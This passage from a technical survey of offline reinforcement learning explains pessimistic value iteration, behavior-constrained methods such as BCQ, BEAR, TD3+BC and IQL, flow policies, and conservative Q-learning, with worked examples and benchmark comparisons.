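- **Optimization error** is how much higher the estimates rate the best policy's actions than the learned policy's actions, along the best policy's path. It is never positive if the learned policy always takes the top-scoring action.

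In the bandit, the agent without a penalty chooses an arm that is worth 0 but estimated at 2.51, so the spurious correlation is 2.51. The intrinsic uncertainty is about 0 because the good arm's estimate is accurate. The optimization error is 1.00 − 2.51 = −1.51. The three terms add up to 1.00, which is the agent's loss.

The errors and the learned policy are called "spuriously correlated" because the same data determine both. If someone chose a policy without looking at the data, unbiased errors would average out to zero along its path. But the learned policy favors actions whose values happen to be overestimated. The best policy depends on the environment, not the dataset, so the errors along its path are not skewed toward overestimates in this way.

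Jin and colleagues remove the spurious correlation with pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards from the last step of an episode:

1. Estimate the value of each action at this step from the recorded rewards and the values already computed for the next step.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a), chosen so that with high probability the estimate is off by no more than Γ for any state and action.
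3. Limit the result to the range of returns that is still possible.
4. Take the action with the highest penalized value in each state, and pass these values on to the step before.

Subtracting the penalty ensures that no score is too high, so the spurious correlation is at most 0. The loss is then at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. Many online algorithms add the same quantity as a bonus to encourage exploration.

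They work out the penalty in full for linear problems, in which the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear functions of *d* known features of the state and action. Let φ be the list of features, and let Λ be a matrix that adds up φφᵀ over the recorded data for that step, plus the identity matrix. The penalty is

Γ(s, a) = c √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ )

with a multiplier *c* proportional to *d* times the length of the episode, up to logarithmic factors. The penalty is large when φ points in a direction that few recorded actions share. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the formula reduces to c/√(n + 1), which is almost the penalty in the bandit example.

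The proof makes no assumption about which states and actions the data cover. It requires only that the rewards and next states in the data come from the environment, so the people or programs that chose the actions may have changed their behavior during collection. If the data cover the best policy's path, the loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded episodes.

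Jin and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm, there is some linear problem and dataset on which the ratio of the algorithm's expected loss to the uncertainty along the best policy's path is at least a fixed constant. Pessimistic value iteration matches this lower bound except for factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the episode. It is therefore minimax optimal up to those factors, meaning that no other algorithm has a substantially better worst case by this measure.

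A pessimistic agent can also outperform the people it learns from. Suppose doctors gave a useless drug, with reward 0, in 9,900 recorded cases and an effective one, with reward 1, in 100 cases. An agent trained to imitate the doctors would prescribe the useless drug 99% of the time. If a pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty of 3/√n from each drug's average reward, where n is the number of recorded cases, the effective drug scores 0.7 and the useless one about −0.03. The agent therefore prescribes the effective drug, despite having far fewer records of it.

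### Tests in a gridworld and four small games

Buckman and colleagues tested their predictions on an 8 × 8 grid with random rewards and moves that went in a random direction 20% of the time. They compared four methods:

- imitation, another name for behavioral cloning;
- a naive method, which takes the data at face value;
- an uncertainty-aware method, which subtracts a penalty based on how often the data contain each action;
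- a proximal method, which penalizes any departure from the recorded behavior and so amounts to a crude uncertainty penalty.

In one gridworld experiment, the dataset stayed at 2,000 transitions while the behavior policy varied from random to optimal. In another, half the recorded actions followed the optimal policy and half were random, and the dataset grew from a single transition to 200,000. The results, averaged over 1,000 trials, matched the theory. The naive method did badly on data from a nearly deterministic policy and approached the optimum as the data grew. The uncertainty-aware method performed best overall. The proximal method improved on imitation but did not approach the optimum, because its penalty remains even when the data describe the grid perfectly. These methods stored their values in a table, so the naive method's failures came from limited data, not from a neural network's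 extrapolation.

The other tests used neural networks on four MinAtar games, simplified versions of Atari games, with 500,000 transitions per dataset. They covered only the proximal form of pessimism, because the researchers knew of no sound way to compute a network's uncertainty. The naive method did well on exploratory data and poorly on data from a near-optimal policy. The pessimistic method matched good data-collecting policies and improved somewhat on more random ones. In one game, Freeway, it barely improved on imitation, while the naive method was close to optimal for some mixtures of good and random play.

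This is weaker evidence than the gridworld results. Each result averages only three trials, and the researchers tuned their settings on two datasets from one of the games. They also report that scores fluctuated widely during training and that many runs scored well early and then dropped sharply.

### Does the theory single out pessimism?

A year later Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, challenged the claim that pessimism is the optimal choice. They studied bandits with a fixed number of recorded pulls for each arm, and algorithms that pick the arm with the highest value of

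estimate + a/√n

A negative *a* gives a lower confidence bound, a positive *a* gives the optimistic rule used for exploration, and *a* = 0 gives the plain average. For every *a* in a suitable range around zero, the worst-case regret is provably as low as any algorithm can achieve, up to a logarithmic factor. By this standard, optimism is as good as pessimism, even though an offline agent has no use for exploration.

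The arm with the fewest recorded pulls determines the worst case. For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 pulls of a worthless arm and a single pull of a good arm whose true mean is 1. The lower bounds on their values are typically −0.03 and −2, so a pessimistic rule takes the worthless arm. The upper bounds are typically 0.03 and 4, so an optimistic rule takes the good one. No rule can determine from the pull counts alone whether the rarely pulled arm is good or bad.

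Xiao and colleagues then proved that no algorithm can be close to the best on every individual problem, which is a demanding but common standard in online bandits. Their proof uses two mirrored problems with two arms each, where the better arm in one is the worse arm in the other. A rule that leans towards one arm has very little regret on the problem where that arm is better, and its worst case is still acceptable. On at least one of the two problems, any single algorithm must do much worse than the rule that leans towards the better arm, by a factor that grows exponentially with the square root of the smaller pull count.

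Even so, they give two reasons to prefer pessimism. The first is that it requires less of the data. A lower confidence bound does well if the data contain many pulls of at least one good arm, while the optimistic rule needs many pulls of every arm that is worse than some good one. If the well-sampled arms are chosen at random, pessimism has the better regret bound at least half the time with two arms, one of them well sampled, and at least 99.6% of the time with ten arms, five of them well sampled. These figures compare bounds rather than actual regret, but in their simulations the share of problems on which pessimism did best also approached 100% as the number of arms grew.

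Their other reason comes from a different way to score algorithms, which divides the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when the best arm is already known. By this measure, pessimism is within a logarithmic factor of optimal, while the optimistic rule and the plain average can be arbitrarily bad. The result of Jin and colleagues uses a similar weighting, so both papers can be right about minimax optimality.

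But this measure is lenient in exactly the cases where pessimism does badly, because it counts a problem as difficult when the log has little data on the best arm. Xiao and colleagues offer the measure as a characterization of pessimism, and it is hard to read as an independent argument for pessimism. A more persuasive, practical reason is that logs from doctors, drivers or trained agents usually contain a good deal of competent behavior and seldom contain every mistake. When the log is mostly bad behavior and the good actions are missing, there is no particular reason to prefer pessimism.

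Li and colleagues later compared forms of pessimism for linear problems with a single decision, using lower bounds built from differently shaped sets of plausible reward functions. The set that limits the largest error in any direction had guarantees at least as good as the others, up to logarithmic factors, and was the only one close to optimal for every class of problem they considered.

### What remains open

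Theorists have largely worked out how much data offline learning needs when the problem is small enough to store in a table. Steier's survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), credits Li and colleagues (2024) with settling the minimax rate for methods that first estimate a model of the environment. Later work extends single-policy guarantees to new settings. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) covers tasks that run indefinitely and score a policy by its average reward. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) considers data that record only an outcome for each whole episode, and finds that learning may be statistically intractable when that outcome is not a sum of rewards.

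The theory is less complete for large problems, where the agent has to approximate values with a limited family of functions, such as those a network of a given size can represent. In most of machine learning it is enough for the family to contain the right answer, but here it is not. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that repeatedly fitting values to bootstrapped targets can diverge even with infinite data, perfect fitting at every round, and a one-parameter family that contains the true values.

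Many guarantees therefore assume Bellman completeness, which means that computing the targets from any function in the family gives another function in the family. A larger family can violate this assumption more than a smaller one, so a bigger network is not a dependable fix. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), it is not known whether it is enough for the family to represent the true values of every policy when the data cover one good policy and come from running some policy. Representing the values of only a single policy is provably not enough.

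Steier adds that practitioners can rarely check completeness, and that theorists understand little about what happens when the assumptions hold only roughly. If the concentrability coefficient is infinite even for the policy of interest, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions. Steier advises estimating coverage first and holding back a new policy when coverage is poor.

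All of these guarantees also require the penalty to exceed the error. Such a penalty can be computed from counts in a tabular problem and from the matrix Λ in a linear one, but deep networks have no comparable formula. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) attributes the practical failures of earlier uncertainty-based methods to poor estimates of uncertainty. If the estimate is too small for an action that the critic overrates, that action can still have the highest score after the penalty is subtracted.

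## Keeping the policy close to the data

Deep networks have no dependable formula for uncertainty, so many offline RL methods use a cruder signal, the distance between the learned policy's actions and the recorded ones. A behavior constraint is a rule or penalty that limits this distance. Constraining the backup, the step that turns an estimate for the next state into a training target, keeps errors from spreading through the critic. The constraint can also apply to the policy the agent ends up running, so that the agent doesn't act on the errors that remain.

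### Sampling likely actions and picking the best

Fujimoto and colleagues started with tabular Q-learning and changed only the maximum in the target, taking it over the actions the dataset contains for the next state. They prove that in a deterministic environment, this rule finds the best policy that uses only recorded transitions. From any state in the data, that policy does at least as well as the behavior policy. The proof requires the data to include at least one action from every nonterminal next state, which holds if the data consist of complete episodes. It does not require the data to cover any other actions.

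When states and actions are continuous, the same state hardly ever occurs twice, so there are no recorded actions to look up. The deep version of the algorithm, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), replaces the lookup with a generative model, a network that learns to produce actions like those in the data for a given state. BCQ chooses an action in three steps:

1. Sample several candidate actions, typically ten, from the generative model.
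2. Shift each candidate by at most Φ, using a small network that learns which shifts raise the critic's score. Fujimoto and colleagues set Φ to 0.05, for actions that run from −1 to 1.
3. Take the shifted candidate with the highest score.

The target uses the same procedure in the next state, so BCQ restricts both the backup and the policy. It also trains two critics and scores each candidate in the target as 0.75 times the lower estimate plus 0.25 times the higher one, which lowers the scores of actions for which the two estimates differ. BCQ is behavioral cloning with one candidate and Φ = 0, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning with unlimited candidates and no limit on the shift.

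On the datasets where standard algorithms had failed, BCQ's value estimates stayed stable, and it was the only method to match or beat the behavior policy on every task. Cloning still did best on expert data. But BCQ did more than copy its data. Trained on 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions, it performed far better than this noisy demonstrator.

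### Support instead of distribution

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* introduced an alternative to BCQ called BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction). Kumar and colleagues objected that BCQ in effect imposes a distribution constraint, which keeps the policy's probabilities close to those of the behavior policy. They proposed a support constraint instead, which rules out actions that the behavior policy takes with probability below some small ε and leaves the policy free to choose among the rest.

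Suppose a state has ten possible actions that appear equally often in the data, and one of them is worth 10 while the others are worth 0. Under a support constraint, the policy can take the good action every time and earn 10. If a distribution constraint instead caps the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, at 0.1, the policy can take the good action only about 26% of the time. It then earns about 2.6, even though the data contain plenty of evidence that the action is good.

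Kumar and colleagues also proved a bound that shows what a constraint gains and costs. Let Π be the set of policies the constraint allows, and suppose the backup uses the best next value that any policy in Π can achieve. C(Π) is the concentrability coefficient for the whole set. It equals 1, its lowest value, if Π contains only the policy that generated the data. The suboptimality constant G(Π) is the most that a single backup can lose because the best next action is off limits. Let δ be the one-round error of the critic, taking the worst policy in Π for each state and averaging over the states in the data. After many rounds,

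average shortfall from the best possible value ≤ γ C(Π) δ / (1 − γ)² + G(Π) / (1 − γ)

A larger set of policies raises C and lowers G. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 9 if allowing every policy gives C = 10 and G = 0, and 5.9 if allowing only the behavior policy gives C = 1 and G = 0.5. An intermediate set with C = 2 and G = 0.1 has a bound of 2.8.

The same pattern appeared in their grid world, where the data came from a policy that headed for the wrong corner. Evaluating only the behavior policy reduced the spread of errors, but the resulting values were suited to reaching the wrong corner. Restricting policies to the data's support kept errors in the poorly covered region and lost little value.

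A further theorem shows that C is finite for the support set. C is at most the behavior policy's coefficient multiplied by 1 + γ(1 − ε) / ((1 − γ) *f*), where *f* is the share of the data from the rarest state that the allowed policies can reach. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and *f* = 1%, the multiplier is 811, so the theorem bounds the errors without guaranteeing that they are small.

In practice nobody knows the behavior policy's support, so BEAR approximates it with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. It relies on a kernel, a similarity score that is highest for identical actions and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

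MMD² = average similarity within the policy's samples + average similarity within the data's samples − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

With many samples, MMD compares whole distributions, but Kumar and colleagues found in simulations that with a few samples it behaves roughly as if the data were spread evenly over their support. BEAR therefore uses about four or five samples. The actor maximizes the critic's score subject to an average MMD of at most 0.05 over the recorded states, and an automatically adjusted penalty weight enforces the limit. To act, the agent samples several actions from the actor and takes the one with the highest score.

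BEAR consistently beat BCQ on data from partly trained agents, where BCQ's results were mostly close to those of cloning. On random data, BCQ did poorly, while an unconstrained algorithm often did well. This would be expected if unseen actions are the main problem, because random data include every action. When Kumar and colleagues replaced MMD with KL divergence, results on the medium-quality data got worse, which they took as support for their distinction.

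### A penalty, and a challenge to the support argument

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put these methods into one framework, behavior regularized actor-critic (BRAC), so that they could change one design choice at a time. BRAC subtracts a penalty λD from the actor's objective, where D is any measure of the divergence between the learned policy and the behavior policy. In the variant called policy regularization, that is the only change. In the variant called value penalty, the target includes the penalty too:

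target = r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − λ D(π, π_b) ], with D measured in the next state

The value penalty lowers the critic's estimate of an action's value if the action leads to a state where the policy departs sharply from the data, even if the action itself is common in the data.

Wu and colleagues tested four simulated robots with five datasets each, and tuned the learning rate and penalty strength separately for every variant. MMD, two ways of estimating KL divergence, and the Wasserstein distance all gave similar results. Two divergences designed to match supports brought no clear benefit. The value penalty did slightly better than policy regularization at its best settings, but was slightly more sensitive to the choice of settings. BCQ was clearly worse than the KL value penalty throughout.

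They also found that BEAR was not working as described. With the recommended MMD limit, the penalty weight rose throughout training because the policy almost never satisfied the limit. BEAR was in effect applying a large penalty, and a fixed penalty did modestly better. They add that if they had reused the settings tuned for MMD, they would have wrongly concluded that KL divergence is worse. Kumar and colleagues say that they did tune KL by hand, so the disagreement remains, but the later paper's search was more systematic.

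Neither result shows whether the distinction matters in general. Wu and colleagues suspect that on walking robots, noise in the behavior policy produces more variety in the states than in the actions taken in any one state, so the data would contain few states like the one with ten equally common actions. They expect support matching could matter in smaller state spaces or in single-step decisions.

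Wu and colleagues found that tuning mattered more than the choice of divergence, and that the critic's estimates were a poor guide to which settings worked, even when the estimates had not diverged. They could choose settings by running policies in the simulator, which someone with only logged data cannot do.

### One cloning term

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, simplified this further. They started from TD3, an online actor-critic method with two critics that uses the lower of their estimates in the target, and added a single term to the actor's objective. The resulting method, TD3+BC, trains the actor to maximize

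2.5 × Q(s, π(s)) / (average of |Q|) − (π(s) − a)²

where *a* is the recorded action. Dividing by the average size of the Q-values keeps the two terms in balance. If actions run from −1 to 1, the cloning term is at most 4 for each component of the action, while Q-values depend on the scale of the reward and may be in the thousands. The only other change is to rescale the state features to a common range.

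If the scaled score rises by 0.2 for each unit of distance *x* from the recorded action, the penalized score 0.2*x* − *x*² is highest at *x* = 0.1, so the actor does best to move 0.1 away. If the score rises by 1 per unit, the actor moves 0.5 away, a quarter of the range. The penalty therefore limits the effect of small critic errors well, but a steep false slope can still pull the actor far from the data.

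On 15 D4RL datasets for walking robots, TD3+BC had a total score of 979.3, against 595.3 for behavior cloning and 974.6 for Fisher-BRC, a more elaborate method. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) scored 764.3 when Fujimoto and Gu reran its released code, but the rerun did not reproduce CQL's published results. TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes, compared with over four hours for CQL. Changing the constant that weights the critic against imitation from 2.5 to 2 or 3 made practically no difference, but performance fell on some tasks at 1, which favors imitation, and at 4, which favors the critic.

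### Improving the policy only once

All the methods so far compute targets from actions that the learned policy proposes, and rely on the constraint to keep those actions familiar. One-step RL never evaluates the learned policy, so its targets don't use those actions. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) first train a critic with SARSA, which uses the recorded next action in the target, so the critic learns the value of the behavior policy. They then improve the policy once against that critic, under a constraint. They tried three constraints: picking the best of several samples from a clone of the behavior policy, a KL penalty, and cloning with more weight on actions that score well.

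The constraint is essential, since critics trained with SARSA still ruined the unconstrained policies in the tandem experiments.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared one policy improvement step with many, using the same KL penalty in both versions. The iterative version alternated between updating the critic and the actor.

| Dataset | One-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.4 |
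| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 47.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 16.3 |

They attribute the pattern to what they call iterative error exploitation. Suppose the dataset causes a fixed error in the estimated reward of each action. The critic's value for a policy is then the policy's true value plus the discounted sum of the errors along its path, as if the errors were extra rewards. Each improvement steers the policy towards these false rewards, and the next evaluation repeats the errors because it uses the same data.

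One grid world example has one good state with a reward of 1 and many bad states whose rewards vary around −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. A single visit to a bad state yields a reward above 1 about 7% of the time, so a few of the many bad states look better than the good one. The policy performed better after one round of improvement than after further rounds.

They tested this explanation on HalfCheetah by training new critics on separate data. Only the original critic's estimates were biased upwards, though the new critics' squared error grew as the policy moved away from the data. Some of the overestimation therefore comes from using the same data to choose actions and to score them.

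More improvement steps help on the random data, where broad coverage keeps the errors small and the behavior policy is so poor that its values are a weak guide to good behavior. But in mixtures of random and medium HalfCheetah data, surprisingly little medium data was enough for the one-step method to do better.

### Implicit Q-learning

Estimating only the behavior policy's value rules out much of the stitching that makes value learning worthwhile. If most robots in a log wander after reaching B, the value of B reflects the wandering rather than the one good route from B to C. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) wanted to build targets that reflect the best recorded action without ever evaluating an unrecorded one.

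Their method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), trains a second network V(s) to estimate the value of a state under good recorded actions. For each recorded state and action, let *u* = Q(s, a) − V(s). Training minimizes the average of the expectile loss:

L(u) = τu² if *u* is positive, and (1 − τ)u² if *u* is negative

At τ = 0.5 the loss is ordinary squared error, and V becomes the average value of the recorded actions. At τ = 0.9, an estimate that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is too high, so V moves towards the value of the best recorded actions.

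Suppose robots in a log docked in the corridor 10% of the time, which is worth 10, and turned back 90% of the time, which is worth 4. At τ = 0.9, V settles at 7, where the upward pull from docking, proportional to 0.1 × 0.9 × 3, equals the downward pull from turning back, proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 × 3. The target for going through the door is again 2 + 0.9 × V.

| τ | V in the corridor | Target for going through the door |
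|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.60 | 6.14 |
| 0.7 | 5.24 | 6.71 |
| 0.9 | 7.00 | 8.30 |
| 0.99 | 9.50 | 10.55 |
| Best recorded action | 10.00 | 11.00 |

If the critic wrongly gave a score of 30 to an action that no robot in the log took, the table would not change, because training never uses that score. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, with exact learning, V never exceeds the value of the best action in the data's support and approaches that value as τ approaches 1.

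IQL uses a separate network V to keep lucky transitions from inflating its value estimates. An expectile taken directly over the targets would favor lucky next states as well as good actions, so an action with a one-in-ten chance of a large reward would look far better than it is. IQL instead trains Q with ordinary squared error towards r + γV(s′), which averages over next states. Noise in the estimates for recorded actions can still mislead it, since a high τ gives most weight to the actions with the highest estimates, even if those estimates are too high.

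Once it has the values, IQL extracts a policy by weighted cloning. It maximizes the average of

exp( w (Q(s, a) − V(s)) ) × log π(a | s)

over the recorded actions. With *w* = 3, an action that scores 1 above V counts about 20 times as much as one that scores the same as V, and one that scores 1 below V counts a twentieth as much. The policy has no influence on the value networks.

Kostrikov and colleagues compared IQL with one-step RL in a small U-shaped maze, using data from one optimal run and 99 random ones. The one-step values fell to nearly zero away from the goal and produced a poor policy, while IQL's values closely matched the optimal ones. IQL also had higher total scores than one-step RL on the larger D4RL tasks.

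| Method | Walking robots, total over 9 datasets | Four-legged robot in mazes, total over 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 466.7 | 100.2 |
| One-step RL | 684.6 | 125.3 |
| TD3+BC | 677.4 | 163.8 |
| CQL | 698.5 | 303.6 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 378.0 |

One round of policy improvement is enough on the walking datasets because they contain many nearly optimal episodes. The larger mazes have few or none, so good results there depend on repeated backups. Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.7 for walking and 0.9 for the mazes, where the higher value was crucial.

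### Familiar actions in unfamiliar states

The methods differ in which actions enter the critic's target and in what limits the final policy.

| Method | Actions in the critic's target | Limit on the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Samples from the generative model, shifted by at most Φ | The same sampling rule |
| BEAR | Samples from the constrained actor | MMD limit, averaged over recorded states |
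| BRAC, policy regularization | The actor's, with no deduction | Divergence penalty |
| BRAC, value penalty | The actor's, minus a divergence penalty | Divergence penalty |
| TD3+BC | The actor's, with no deduction | Squared distance from the recorded action |
| One-step RL | Recorded actions only | One constrained improvement |
| IQL | Recorded actions only, weighted towards the best | Weighted cloning |

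All of these limits constrain which action the agent takes in a given state, but none directly controls which states it reaches. The guarantee for BCQ's tabular version assumes a deterministic environment, where repeating a recorded action leads to the recorded next state. If each recorded action instead has a 1% chance of leading to a state outside the log, an agent that takes only recorded actions has a 63% chance of leaving the recorded states at least once in 100 steps. Small imitation errors also lead the agent away from the recorded states, as they do in cloning.

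The constraint offers little help in unfamiliar states because training enforced it only on recorded states. Both the policy network and BCQ's generative model must extrapolate there. BCQ and BEAR also use the critic to choose among actions when acting, and its scores may be wrong in those states even for ordinary actions.

Fujimoto and Gu ran each trained policy for ten episodes and found that, for every offline method they tried, the worst episode often scored far below the average. The scores of policies trained online with TD3 varied little. An average score can therefore hide occasional serious failures in offline policies. TD3+BC always takes the same action in the same state, so randomness in the policy cannot explain its variation. They suggested that the offline policies generalize poorly to states missing from the data, but did not test this directly.

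Kumar and colleagues note that constraining actions can also be too strict, especially when the data come from a mixture of policies. A constraint on states would allow an unusual action that leads straight back to well-covered states.

### What careful tuning adds

Two years after TD3+BC appeared, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much of the progress since then came from details that papers barely mention. They kept the cloning penalty and added five such details, and named the result ReBRAC:

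- three hidden layers in each network instead of two;
- layer normalization in the critic;
- larger training batches on the walking tasks;
- a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99 in the mazes;
- separate penalty weights for the actor and the critic's target.

The discount factor matters because the maze robot is rewarded only for reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps 0.7% of its value, compared with 61% at 0.999. The penalty in ReBRAC's target is the squared distance between the policy's next action and the recorded next action, so ReBRAC restricts both the backup and the policy, as BRAC's value penalty does.

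Tarasov and colleagues also retuned TD3+BC and IQL in the same way, choosing settings on four training runs and reporting how the final policies from ten new runs scored. They took the CQL scores from earlier papers. The table gives average normalized scores.

| Tasks | TD3+BC | IQL | CQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots (18 datasets) | 70.3 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 81.2 |
| Four-legged robot in mazes (6) | 28.7 | 58.3 | 50.6 | 76.8 |
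| Robot hand (12) | 49.9 | 53.4 | 40.3 | 58.6 |

ReBRAC's most informative gain over TD3+BC was in the mazes. Even after retuning, TD3+BC scored 0 in both of the largest mazes, where ReBRAC scored 60.4 and 54.4. ReBRAC also uses simple cloning penalties, so such methods can solve many of these tasks with suitable networks, discount factors and penalties, although TD3+BC's failure had suggested otherwise. ReBRAC's scores still varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 25 points, and the tuning relied on the simulator.

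### Policies that can represent several choices

Most of these methods use an actor that outputs a single action, or a bell curve centered on one. This causes trouble when the data contain several good choices. Suppose half the recorded robots steered left around a pillar, an action of −1, and the other half steered right, an action of +1. TD3+BC penalizes the squared distance from the recorded actions, which is smallest on average at 0. The penalty therefore pushes the policy toward an action that never appears in the data and sends the robot into the pillar.

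Flow and diffusion policies avoid this because they generate actions from random noise. A diffusion policy removes noise step by step until an action remains, and a flow policy moves the noise towards an action along a learned direction field. When trained by cloning, either policy can steer left for some noise values and right for others. Training them to raise the critic's score is difficult because gradients have to pass back through every step, which takes a lot of computation and can be unstable.

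The method in *Flow Q-Learning* (2025), known as FQL, leaves the cloned flow policy alone and trains a separate policy that turns noise *z* into an action in one step. That policy minimizes

−Q(s, π(s, z)) + λ ‖π(s, z) − π_flow(s, z)‖²

The formula resembles TD3+BC, with the flow policy's output in place of the recorded action. Both policies start from the same noise *z*, so when the flow policy turns *z* into "left", the formula pulls the new policy towards left rather than towards the average of left and right.

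The other common approach goes back to BCQ. In *Value Flows* (2025), the offline agent samples N actions from a cloned flow policy and takes the one with the highest score. This rule implicitly limits the KL divergence from the clone, because no action can become more than N times as likely as it was under the clone. Over a long task, the limit still allows large changes in behavior. Suppose the clone produces a harmful action 0.1% of the time and the critic wrongly scores it above all others. With N = 16, the agent takes it about 1.6% of the time, and the chance of taking it at least once in 100 steps rises from about 10% to about 80%.

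Roboticists now use this rule with large pretrained models. In *VGAS*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that turns camera images and an instruction into short sequences of robot movements, using only five demonstrations per task. The model usually reached for the right object but narrowly missed when the object's position changed, a small-scale example of states the data do not cover. Using a critic to pick the best of N proposed sequences, both when computing the critic's training targets and when the robot acts, consistently raised success rates on simulated manipulation tasks.

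Researchers increasingly test such methods on *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark built for offline agents that must reach specified goals. Recent papers mostly use versions of its tasks with a single goal and an ordinary reward. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these as long robotics tasks with infrequent rewards and data that mix many ways of acting. The score is the percentage of episodes that reach the goal. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025), which covers 73 tasks from OGBench and D4RL, measures it after a fixed number of training steps, so no method benefits from a checkpoint that scored well by chance.

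*Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its one-step flow method averaged 68% on six OGBench tasks, compared with 63% for SORL-8, which generates an action in several steps, and 47% for FQL. The method reached 94% in a medium-sized maze with a simulated humanoid and 91% in a large maze with the four-legged robot. Six tasks are a small sample, and the ranking may change with a different selection.

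The same paper also tested two D4RL tasks in which a robot hand turns a pen. Its method averaged 79, the best of the methods compared. Three years earlier, Tarasov and colleagues had reported averages of about 79 for retuned IQL and 98 for ReBRAC on datasets with the same names. The two papers used different test procedures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a more expressive policy does not always beat a well-tuned simple one.

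Newer methods also reuse older value-learning techniques. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) uses IQL's expectile loss, typically with τ = 0.7, to find the better recorded actions and guide a one-step flow policy towards them.

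## Lowering the values of unseen actions: conservative Q-learning

Behavior constraints keep the policy away from actions that the critic overrates, but many of them leave the wrong scores in place. In the 2020 paper that introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL), Kumar and colleagues trained critics on Hopper's expert data and, in each state, compared the highest score among a batch of random actions with the recorded action's score. Under BEAR, the support-constraint method, the highest-scoring random action scored above the recorded one, the gap grew during training, and the policy's performance eventually deteriorated. Under CQL, which changes how the critic learns, the recorded actions generally scored higher and performance did not deteriorate.

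### The objective, term by term

CQL keeps the critic's ordinary training loss and adds two terms to it. It minimizes

α × [ average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions ] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

The last part of the loss is the Bellman error, the squared distance between the critic's score for a recorded action and its bootstrapped target. The first average lowers the scores of the actions the policy favors. If the critic overrates an action, the policy soon favors it, and this term then lowers its score. The second average has a minus sign, so minimizing the loss raises the scores of recorded actions. The weight α sets the strength of both averages. CQL lowers the values of unfamiliar actions only in states from the dataset, because the loss uses no other states.

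To see the effect, suppose a table stores a separate value for each action. The part of the loss that involves one action in one state is

α [ π(a | s) − π_b(a | s) ] Q(s, a) + ½ π_b(a | s) (Q(s, a) − target)²

The squared error has the weight π_b(a | s) because that is the action's share of the state's records. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to Q(s, a) is zero:

α [ π(a | s) − π_b(a | s) ] + π_b(a | s) (Q(s, a) − target) = 0

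Dividing by π_b(a | s) and rearranging gives the update:

new Q(s, a) = target − α ( π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) − 1 )

An action's value goes down if the policy takes it more often than it appears in the data, and up if the policy takes it less often.

Take a state with two actions and α = 1:

| | Share of the data | Policy's probability | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.8 | 0.2 | −(0.2/0.8 − 1) = +0.75 |
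| Second action | 0.2 | 0.8 | −(0.8/0.2 − 1) = −3 |

The state's value under the policy changes by 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.25. Its value under the behavior policy does not change, because 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 3 = 0. The reduction accumulates through bootstrapping. If both actions lead back to the same state and γ = 0.99, the value ends up 2.25/(1 − 0.99) = 225 too low.

### A behavior constraint in disguise

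Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* that, without approximation error, CQL underestimates a policy's value by the policy's chi-squared divergence from the behavior policy. This divergence is the squared difference between the two policies' probabilities for each action, divided by the action's share of the data and summed over all actions. The 2.25 in the example is this divergence, calculated as 0.36/0.8 + 0.36/0.2.

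Kumar and colleagues prove that choosing the policy with the highest CQL value is the same as maximizing the return in the environment estimated from the data, minus α times this divergence in every state the policy visits. So when values are stored exactly in a table, CQL is a behavior constraint, but unlike BCQ and BEAR, it doesn't need to model the behavior policy.

The effect of the CQL penalty depends on how α compares with the size of the rewards. In the earlier example of a single decision with ten equally common actions, one action is worth 10 and the others 0. With α = 1, the best policy under the penalty takes the good action 55% of the time and earns 5.5. With α at 0.5 or lower, it takes the good action every time. If the good action were worth 1 instead of 10, α would have to be ten times smaller to have the same effect.

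### The version used in practice

The policy changes throughout training, and evaluating each version fully would be expensive. Kumar and colleagues therefore push down on the actions that a policy maximizing the current critic would choose. They pick the distribution of actions with the highest average score plus entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. In that distribution, each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q), and the first term of the objective becomes a log-sum-exp:

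α × average of [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ] + ½ × Bellman error

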